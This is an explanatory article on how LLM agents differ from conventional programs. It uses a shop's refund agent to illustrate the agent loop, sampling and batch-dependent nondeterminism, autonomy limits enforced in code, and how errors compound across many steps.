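# How LLM agents differ from conventional software: variable behaviour, growing autonomy and enforced limits

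## What an LLM agent is and how it differs from a conventional program

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text piece by piece, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code. A conventional program also takes actions and reads results, but a programmer decided beforehand which action follows which. In an agent, the model makes that choice while the software is running, and it may choose differently next time. Most of what is unusual about testing, supervising and restricting agents follows from this difference.

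Customer service is a convenient example because the actions are familiar and some cost money. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Claude developer Anthropic, lists refunds among the actions that suit a support agent. Suppose an online shop's agent can look up orders, issue refunds and hand cases to staff. A customer writes that the headphones in order A173 arrived broken and asks for the money back.

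### One request, step by step

The model on its own can do nothing about the headphones, since all it produces is text. The rest is the work of the harness, the ordinary code around the model that builds its input, runs the actions it asks for and keeps track of what has happened so far. The arrangement is simple enough that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write it as a sum: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. (Vocabulary differs a little. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, keep "harness" for the code that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold".)

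For the broken headphones, the harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions, its refund policy and a description of each available tool. The model answers with a line of structured text:

```
{"tool": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173"}}
```

This is a tool call, a request for the harness to do something. The harness reads it and queries the order database, which shows that the $80 order was paid for by card and delivered 12 days ago. The harness adds this result to its record and calls the model again. The model outputs a call to the refund tool for $80, and the payment system confirms the refund. When called a third time, the model writes a message telling the customer that the money is on its way. Because the message contains no tool call, the harness ends the run. Developers commonly add another stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds,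 in case the model keeps calling tools. A run is one attempt at one task, from request to stop, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions and results within it.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also follows a refund dispute, write one round of this loop as

S → Y → A → O → S′

| Symbol | Meaning | First round of the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| S | State: everything the system has available before the round | The request, the conversation, the refund policy, the tools, the current order database |
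| Y | Output: the text that the model generates | The line of structured text above |
| A | Action: what the harness reads out of that text | Query the database for order A173 |
| O | Observation: what the tool or the outside world returns | Delivered 12 days ago, $80, card |
| S′ | Updated state, from which the next round starts | The old state plus what just happened |

They split S further into the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory or retrieved documents, the available tools, and the environment, which includes things that change, such as databases and the clock. The action is A = Parse(Y), and the updated state is S′ = Update(S, Y, A, O). The observation O depends on the action and on the environment at that moment, so the same lookup can return a different result an hour later. The model receives only the parts of S that the harness writes into its input.

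In another run of the same request, Y might contain the tool name `escalate_case` instead of `lookup_order`. This difference of a few characters changes everything after Y, and the customer ends up waiting for a member of staff.

### The same job in conventional code

A conventional version of the refund service would have the customer fill in a form, and its core might look like this:

```
if days_since_delivery <= 30 and amount <= 100:
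    issue_refund(amount)
else:
    send_to_staff(order)
```

The programmer has written two fixed branches, and a reviewer can read both. The type system rejects an amount that isn't a number. A test can require that an $80 order delivered 12 days ago produces a refund of exactly $80. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, express the underlying assumption as s(k+1) = f(s(k), x(k)), meaning that the same state s and the same input x should lead to the same next state. If the program treats Tuesday's customers differently from Monday's, somebody changed the code, the configuration or the data, and the developer can find out which.

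An agent lacks much of this. Its code shows which tools exist, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the code which tools the model will call, or how many times the harness will have to call the model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes how a test may pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system, leaving the developer to work out whether the failure is a real defect or an unlucky run. Correctness therefore becomes a rate, and Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 94% of the time, which may be fine in one setting and unusable in another. For a shop with 1,000 refund requests a week, that means 60 failures, which could range in severity from a clumsy apology to $80 sent to the wrong person.

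More things can also change an agent's behaviour than a conventional program's. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, notes that an edit to a prompt, a model or an interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted. The model often belongs to another company, which updates it on its own schedule.

These differences apply to only part of the system. The function that moves the money is conventional code in both versions, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) predicts that work needing exact deterministic behaviour will stay in traditional software, which agents will use as a tool. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, says engineers could program an agent's flexibility by hand, but that such code gets harder to maintain and extend as the options multiply. This is a weak reason to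 use an agent for a two-branch refund rule, but a stronger one when a customer writes that the left earpiece is dead, the parcel came late and the shop has charged twice.

### Agents and workflows

A program that uses a language model is an agent only if the model decides the order of the steps during the run, rather than the programmer beforehand. Suppose the shop's code sends each message to a model and asks whether it concerns a refund, a technical fault or something else. For refunds, the code then looks up the order, applies the 30-day rule and has the model word the reply. The code always calls the model at the same two points. Anthropic calls this a workflow, a system whose models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and keeps the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Reid and colleagues similarly do not count a system as an agent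 if it lacks the loop of planning, acting and observing.

The boundary between workflows and agents is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic's list of workflows includes "orchestrator-workers", in which a central model splits a task into subtasks that no programmer listed in advance, and that seems rather like an agent. Either way, Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, often a single model call. Workflows are predictable on well-defined tasks, while agents are useful when nobody can foresee the number of steps. However, agents cost more to run, and their errors can build on one another.

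### Ordinary software varies too

Conventional programs are not always deterministic either. Two threads of one program can finish in either order, networks drop connections, and live data changes between queries. Engineers call a test "flaky" when it passes and fails without any change to the code, and *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) lists concurrency, test order, networks, randomness, time and dependence on external state among the causes. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) gives rough figures for one programming language. Of 53 flaky tests, 33.9% were caused by asynchronous waits (code that has to wait for a background operation), 24.5% by concurrency and 9.4% by the network.

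The conventional refund program faces all of these hazards. If two copies handle the same order at the same time, the customer may get paid twice. The agent faces the same hazards because its harness and tools are ordinary software. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, timeouts and retries as sources of variation in an agent, along with the model.

But developers had fixed all 53 of those tests. In a conventional program, the timing varies but the intended action doesn't, so a varying action is a bug, and someone can add a lock or a longer wait. Even when a program picks a branch at random, a programmer has listed the branches and set the odds. An agent's choice of action varies in normal operation, partly because the software usually draws at random among the model's likely next words. Developers can suppress some of this variation, and they can replay a run exactly under tightly matched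 conditions. Replay helps with diagnosis more than it helps the shop, because conditions will be different for the next customer.

An LLM agent is non-deterministic in the sense that requests that look identical to the user can produce different behaviour. Mandl and colleagues treat two results y and y′ as equivalent when π(y) = π(y′), where π keeps only the properties that later steps use. For a refund, those properties would be the order, the amount and whether money moved. Two results that differ only in the wording of an apology are therefore equivalent, while a refund and an escalation are different results.

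### What the instructions leave open

Even if every run repeated perfectly, an agent would still differ from a conventional program in when ambiguities in its instructions are resolved. The shop's instructions to its agent are in English and can be read in more than one way. "Refund customers whose goods arrived damaged" does not specify whether a crushed box with working headphones counts, or whether the refund includes shipping. Requirements for conventional software usually start out as prose too, but the programmer has to resolve each such question once in code, perhaps badly, and the answer then applies to every customer. With an agent, the model resolves these questions again in each run.

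Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill such gaps. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), left some out of each prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, such as a weather warning where it matters, the figure was 22.9%, and refund rules are mostly conditional. When the model version changed, unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to lose more than 20% in accuracy. Stating every requirement doesn't easily solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew longer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones probably guess better, but they still have to guess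 what this particular shop wants.

An ambiguous instruction often produces consistent behaviour, so consistency doesn't show that the instruction was clear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) compared programming tasks with versions that left out part of the description. Inconsistency between a model's answers rose 2.79-fold on average when details were missing. Yet for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks drawn from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the model wrote ten programs that all behaved alike. Similarly, a shop whose agent refunds shipping every time might be losing money it never meant to give away.

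An LLM agent also chooses its tools by their written descriptions, so a wrong description can lead it to misuse a tool. *AI Insights* gives the hypothetical example of a developer who mistakenly describes a pricing function as a weather forecast, which leads the model to try to predict the weather with it. A conventional program would call the function correctly regardless of its description.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

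When people ask how autonomous an agent is, they often mean one of three different things: its capability (what it is able to do), its authority (what it is allowed to do) or its autonomy (what it does without asking a person). Suppose the shop's payment tool accepts a refund of any size, but the shop permits its agent to refund only up to $100 and requires a member of staff to approve anything over $50. The agent's capability then has no upper limit, its authority stops at $100 and its autonomy stops at $50.

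An agent can therefore have a tool without having permission to use it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can compose a valid order to a stockbroker but is forbidden to place one. According to the paper, role descriptions and instructions may steer a model but do not set an enforceable limit. In terms of the loop, a sentence in the prompt such as "never refund more than $100" influences Y. Enforcing that limit requires checking A against a policy the model cannot rewrite, before A reaches the payment system.

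*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, compares the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to get approval. It adds that a less capable system can be given more freedom within a narrow task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's decision. By this definition, an agent that has only a calculator but runs unattended all day is more autonomous than one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback. Zheng and colleagues put permission and supervision on a single scale of "allowed autonomy". Treating the two separately is useful because the shop can then raise the refund limit to $500 and still have a person approve every payment.

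Organisations manage this through progressive autonomy, bounded autonomy or both. Progressive autonomy means reducing human checks in stages as evidence of good performance accumulates, and restoring them when performance falls. The shop might review every refund in the first month and one in ten after that. Bounded autonomy means letting the agent act without asking, within limits it cannot change. For example, a payment service could reject any refund above $100, whatever the model outputs.

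"Progressive autonomy" and "bounded autonomy" are working terms, and authors use them differently. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, use "progressive autonomy" much as above, with a customer-service email agent as their example. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) uses "graduated autonomy" and tracks it separately for each skill. For Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, bounded autonomy is a way of building the system in which the model proposes actions and the business application checks and executes them. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) uses "bounded agentic systems" for those whose tools and stopping conditions are fixed in advance. In *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, "progressive autonomy" is a ladder from manual control to full automation,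 and "bounded autonomy" is its Level 3, which a system reaches only after a record of typically hundreds of operations without incident. The refund agent would need such a record to have bounded autonomy in the *Safe-SDL* sense, but could have it in Sohail and Haider's sense from the first day if its limits are in the code.

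## Why the same request can produce different text

In the refund example, one run began with a call to `lookup_order` and another with a call to `escalate_case`, although the customer's message was the same. This difference can arise inside the model call, either because the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random or because the arithmetic behind the choice can vary slightly between calls. Developers can turn off the random picking with a setting, but variation in the arithmetic is harder to control.

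### From scores to a choice

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and computes a score for every token on the list. Engineers call these scores logits. They can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the software converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

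p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, making the highest-scoring token more likely, while a high temperature narrows them.

Hydari and Iqbal give made-up scores for a support agent's possible actions. Three of these scores appear below. A real model splits a name like `lookup_order` into several tokens, so the choice happens at the first token that differs. At T = 1, the exponentials of the three scores are 12.18, 3.86 and 2.72, which add up to 18.76. The probability of looking up the order is 12.18 / 18.76, or 64.9%.

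| Next action | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 64.9% | 87.0% |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 20.6% | 8.7% |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 14.5% | 4.3% |

To choose, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.649 leads to a lookup, one between 0.649 and 0.855 to an escalation, and a higher one to a clarifying question. A draw of 0.70 therefore escalates the case to staff. At T = 0.5, the lookup range extends to 0.870, so the same draw leads to a lookup. At T = 1, about 351 out of 1,000 such requests would start with something other than a lookup, compared with about 130 at T = 0.5.

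Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, the agent above could look up the order or escalate, but not ask a clarifying question.

The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the whole list again, so small chances of variation add up over a reply. Even if the leading token has a 99% probability at every step, a 100-token reply has only a 37% chance of using the leading token throughout. Most of the resulting differences are in wording, but a few can change which tool the agent calls or the amount of a refund.

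### What a random seed fixes

The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same sequence. If the draw is 0.70 again and the probabilities haven't changed, the agent will escalate again. Sampling can therefore be repeatable at any temperature. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script in which two copies of GPT-2, a small, old model, produce the same text from the same seed.

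However, the seed fixes only the random draws. If the boundary between lookup and escalation moves from 0.6495 to 0.6493, a draw of 0.6494 selects escalation instead of lookup. The seed also doesn't control the model's input, which changes if the harness inserts the current time or the order record has been updated.

On a shared server, the same seed may not produce the same random draws, because the server processes many requests together in a batch and a request's draws can depend on its place in that batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tying the random number generator's state to the request. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, has a deterministic mode that computes the random element directly from the seed (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). When *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues,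 2026) tested that mode, seeded outputs still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used top-p sampling or temperature zero. Some commercial providers also offer a seed setting, but they promise only a best effort at repeatable output.

### Temperature zero

At T = 0, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so software handles this setting separately and always takes the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, so one would expect the same prompt to give the same text every time.

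On most services, setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same text each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes the best-known demonstration. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so at least 72 texts differ from one another only after that point.

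When the researchers then replaced some of the server's arithmetic routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same.

### How other people's requests get into the arithmetic

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation. In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but with rounding it may not. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

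A model performs billions of additions to produce one token, and their order depends on how busy the server is. The model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many small processing units. Routines called kernels divide the work among these units so that few sit idle. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two units and a row of four numbers to add. If the server has only one request, the kernel splits the row between the units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four requests, each unit can take whole rows, so the kernel adds each row from left to right, computing ((a + b) + c) + d.

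Suppose the four numbers are 1, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 0.0016, with rounding to bfloat16 after each step. The quiet server gets 1.0078 and the busy one gets 1. (Real GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so the differences are smaller than this.)

The shop's agent can therefore compute different scores for the same complaint on a quiet Sunday night and in the Monday morning rush. No other customer's text leaks into the reply, but the number of other requests is enough to change the rounding. That number can change many times during a single reply because servers add new requests and remove finished ones between tokens. Xin and colleagues describe how rounding can also change when servers reuse stored intermediate results for text they have already processed, because this changes how the kernel groups its additions. Such reuse is likely to be common with agents, since the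 harness resends the conversation with new text added in every round.

When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab computed one row of a matrix product on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the two results differed. A popular explanation for varying results is instead that a GPU runs thousands of small tasks in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order, and adds up their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to thread scheduling, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab quotes and corrects. Finishing order matters only for kernels that add results as they arrive, and a typical language model doesn't need such kernels to generate text. The lab's researchers also multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, with plenty of parallel work and rounding, and got exactly the same result each time.

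A server that receives the same set of requests will produce the same text. It looks unpredictable to each user because they don't control what everyone else sends. The same effect occurs on ordinary processors. To make the text repeatable, engineers only need to stop the batch from affecting the order of the additions, and don't have to control the timing of thousands of threads.

### Why near-ties matter

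A rounding difference changes the text produced by greedy decoding only if it changes which token has the highest score. The softmax formula shows that this is less likely when one token is far more probable than the rest. At T = 1, a small change Δz in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)Δz. If Δz is 0.02, a probability of 50% changes by half a percentage point, while a probability of 99% changes by only 0.02 points.

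Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models on four types of chip, repeating each test 50 times. The noise was noticeable for probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, and negligible near 0 and 1. It also affects sampling above temperature zero, where it shifts the boundaries between tokens.

Yuan and colleagues recorded one such flip. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding produced a different word. Runs rarely converge again after a split, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, served 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

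In clear cases, such as when the lookup has a 99% probability, the server's load will almost never change what the refund agent does. But if the box is crushed and the headphones still work, "refund" and "escalate" might be almost equally likely, and then the number of other people using the server can determine whether the customer gets the money straight away.

### How much the results vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero under 12 runtime configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The most variable model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. In bfloat16, its output differed between configurations on more than 90% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or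 about three problems. Its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The two models that don't reason at length had standard deviations in accuracy of less than two points on AIME'24.

Using 32-bit numbers cut the share of MATH500 problems with diverging outputs to 2.2%, but doubled memory use and running time. The researchers' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept that share below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation.

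These tests changed the hardware as well as the batch, so they exaggerate the variation a shop would see from one hour to the next. Xin and colleagues changed only the load, giving Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model, 1,319 school maths problems at three load levels with greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%), while overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Most of the variation was therefore in the wording or the intermediate steps. At the same 2.5% rate, the load would affect 25 of a shop's 1,000 weekly refund decisions, although refund disputes may produce more near-ties than school arithmetic does. The shop's average success rate could stay steady, so the shop couldn't rely on it to detect the problem.

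### What repeatable text costs

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on how many other requests share the batch. Engineers achieve this by fixing the order of the additions. In the four-number example, the kernel would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when the server is busy and splitting the row is wasted effort.

Making a server's output deterministic slows it down. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B. The normal server took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55, which a better kernel reduced to 42. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

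In January 2026, Gond and colleagues pointed out that this slowdown affects every request in the batch. A server with 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

Their alternative, LLM-42, checks the text after generating it. The server produces a run of tokens at full speed with the ordinary kernels, then feeds them through the same model again in a block of fixed size, which keeps the order of additions the same. Checking is much quicker than generating because the model can process the whole block at once. If the two passes match, the server releases the text. Otherwise, it keeps everything before the first mismatch, uses the checking pass's token at that point, discards the rest and continues generating from there. For example, if the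 fast pass produced `escalate_case` and the check produced `lookup_order`, the harness would receive only `lookup_order`.

LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second in the 11-request test. More than half of requests needed no rollback, and in the worst workload the server recomputed 11% of tokens. Developers can also turn on determinism for individual requests, so a company could accept the overhead for audits and tests but not for ordinary chat.

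Two later systems avoid the checking pass. CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries during text generation, so the ordinary kernels always use the same order. In one test, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds on a normal server, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Detent, which Xin and colleagues released in November 2026, fixes the choice of kernels in advance. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the variation comes from servers switching between them as the batch changes. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program.

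Each team measured its own system on workloads it chose, so these figures aren't a neutral ranking. Detent's speed also depends on predicting the traffic correctly. In one test, settings tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long on long documents as the right settings did. Still, the overhead has fallen from about 60% in Thinking Machines Lab's test to an average of around 10% in Detent's, little more than a year later. At that level, overhead alone is a weak reason to refuse repeatable text where it is useful.

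AI developers also want reproducibility for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. One program often generates the text while another updates the model, and training can collapse if the two compute slightly different probabilities. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary serving, while the run with Detent remained stable.

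All these guarantees hold only if the model, hardware, software version and number of GPUs stay the same. A business that rents its model from another company usually controls none of them.

### Repeatable is not the same as predictable

Even with a fully repeatable model, the shop's customers are guaranteed the same reply only if they send identical text about the same order, which rarely happens. One writes "the headphones arrived broken" and another "my headphones were broken when they came", and their order numbers also differ. The model computes different scores for these inputs, and one of them may produce a near-tie where the other doesn't. Batch invariance doesn't ensure that similar messages get similar replies, and researchers have measured substantial effects from rewording alone.

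The two-branch refund program is predictable because a reviewer can tell from its rule how it will handle a new order. A language model has no such rule, so the shop has to run it on a message to see how it responds. If the model is repeatable, the shop can rely on that result for that one message.

Deterministic output can also make mistakes more persistent. If sampling leads the agent to refuse a valid refund one time in five, a customer who tries again will probably succeed. If greedy decoding on a repeatable server produces the refusal, the same message in the same circumstances will fail every time. Wrongly granting refunds is worse for the shop. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism makes an exploit reliable once found. If a customer discovered wording that produced an undeserved $100 refund and shared it, it would be more likely to work for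 others.

### The case for keeping the variation

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic output should not be the default aim. In their view, a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and reducing that range to one answer hides the model's uncertainty. In the example above, greedy decoding would produce a lookup every time, hiding the 35% probability of something else.

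They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means that every character is the same. Distributional reproducibility means that the proportions stay the same. For example, if 65% of runs start with a lookup this week, 65% will next week too. Semantic stability means that the customer gets the same decision, even if the wording differs. They want developers to aim for stable proportions and stable decisions, and to keep bitwise determinism for debugging, regression tests and some kinds of training.

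One study tested 17 models on four language tasks, each with reworded and altered versions. It compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote among ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. With voting, Claude's accuracy on the altered versions was 85% to 91% of its accuracy on the originals, compared with 79% to 82% for the single answer.

This comparison is between ten answers and one, so the improvement may come from voting, which takes ten times as many model calls and itself removes variation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that deterministic serving does harm. Developers can also vote with repeatable serving, by using ten different seeds to draw ten different answers and reproduce them later. The results are evidence against judging a model by one answer at temperature zero, which is a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, "Why Deterministic Inference Kills".

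That narrower claim matters for an agent that handles money. If a wrong refund has a 1% probability as the response to some message, greedy tests of that message will never show it. An agent that samples will make the mistake about ten times in 1,000 such requests. Testing the message 100 times with sampling would have a 63% chance of revealing the error. Switching the live agent to greedy decoding removes the error for that exact message, but a rewording can still make the wrong refund the most probable action. Joshi and colleagues report that harmful outputs absent from greedy runs appeared with modest sampling or paraphrased prompts. The shop would have to try many wordings, each more than once, to find out how its agent treats broken headphones.

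## How differences spread through a task, and how consistency is measured

Two runs of the broken-headphones request might have the same customer message, shop instructions and order database. In both, the model begins its output with `{"tool": "`, but the next token starts the name `lookup_order` in the first run and `escalate_case` in the second.

The first run continues as in the earlier example, with a lookup, an $80 refund and a message to the customer. In the second run, the harness opens a ticket and adds the result to the model's input, perhaps "case opened, reply within two working days". The model passes this on to the customer, who must wait for somebody to read the ticket, and the run ends. The order record never entered the model's input, so the model had no amount or delivery date to base a refund on.

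Hydari and Iqbal explain how differences spread using two nested loops. Within a model call, each token becomes part of the input for the next token. Across rounds, each action determines what the harness adds to the input for the next call. A chatbot also has the first loop, but a different token there usually changes only the wording.

Some differences in trajectory don't change the outcome. In a third run, the model might ask for a photo of the damage before looking up the order, and then refund the same $80. An auditor may care about the extra step, and the shop pays for an extra model call.

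In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report two runs of the same task that diverged early and ended differently. They set the temperature to zero and asked Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, to add a method to part of Django, a popular web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

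In their experiments, the median pair of runs diverged within the first 1% of tokens. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median split was at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. An early split doesn't prove that the first different token caused the failure, though, because the runs had many later chances to differ. To establish the cause, a tester would have to restart the agent many times from each branch and compare the success rates.

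### Where variation enters

Sampling and serving, the two sources inside the model call, account for only part of the variation in an agent's behaviour. Hydari and Iqbal group sources of variation by the system layer where each enters. The table shows five of their layers for the refund agent.

| Layer | What can differ between runs | Example | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw among likely tokens | The model escalates instead of looking up the order | Same seed, model, input and settings |
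| Serving | The token probabilities, because of batching, hardware or model version | A near-tie goes the other way on a busy morning | Control of the server, which customers of a hosted model usually lack |
| Context | The text that the harness assembles for the model | A search returns last year's refund policy | Save the assembled text and reuse it |
| Parsing and orchestration | How the harness reads the output, and when it retries or gives up | The harness rejects a badly formed refund call and sends the case to staff | Same parser, validation rules and timing |
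| Tools and environment | What an action returns | The payment service times out | Recorded or simulated results |

Their sixth layer is the business consequence, such as a wrong refund. Variation appears in this layer but starts elsewhere, and no seed controls it. Hydari and Iqbal want developers to distinguish between the source of variation, its manifestation and its consequence. An unlucky draw is a source, the escalation call is its manifestation in the record of the run, and the customer's two-day wait is the consequence.

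Separating these sources of variation helps the shop choose the right fix. Suppose two customers with the same complaint get different decisions. Lowering the temperature will help if the source was sampling. If one run retrieved last year's policy and the other this year's, the model may have correctly applied the policy it retrieved each time, and the developer needs to repair the search instead.

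### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a task needs n steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. The probability of getting the first two right is p × p. Each further step multiplies this by p, so the probability of getting all n right is pⁿ.

In Alenezi's example, an agent that is right 95% of the time at each step has about a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

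This formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better. Suppose it notices 80% of failed steps and retries each of those once, again with a 95% chance of success. The success rate per step becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

and 0.988²⁰ is about 0.79. Success has more than doubled, although the model is no better at any single attempt. But a retry may fail for the same reason as the first attempt, for example because a tool's description is misleading. If only half of the retries work, the rate per step is 0.97 and success over 20 steps falls to 0.54.

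The assumption that agents notice 80% of their mistakes also looks generous. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined the first mistakes in 1,122 runs and found that agents rarely detected them and usually failed to recover. If the agent notices only one failure in five, success over 20 steps is about 0.44. The paper used language models to classify the mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. So a faulty action late in a run often results from an earlier bad plan. If the refund agent misreads a damage claim as a change of mind, its later tool calls may all be well formed and still produce the wrong result, and retrying the last call won't help.

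The formula also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. In the same data, software-engineering agents got a step wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%.

If p is the average success rate per step, positive correlation between errors normally raises the chance that every step succeeds above pⁿ. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs. If the failures always happen together, both steps succeed in 90%. Correlation concentrates the same number of failures in fewer runs, so more runs have none. Alenezi, however, calls pⁿ an upper bound because errors can cascade, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives a success rate that falls faster than pⁿ when errors are positively correlated.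 That derivation correctly shows that the number of failures varies more from run to run, but it doesn't follow that flawless runs become rarer.

The software-engineering figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If each step depended only on the one before it, about 4.8% of steps in a long run would be wrong. With that average, the formula predicts that 37% of 20-step runs would be flawless. The actual share would be 0.97²⁰, or 54%, because two in five errors follow another error.

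*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the formula by giving agents pieces of work one at a time and then in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single pieces, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-piece chains, but it passed 72.7%. The paper gives two reasons for the gap. A model that succeeds on the early parts of a chain tends to succeed on the later ones too. The grading of chains also checks only the final piece and the earlier results it depends on, so part of the gap comes from mistakes that aren't counted.

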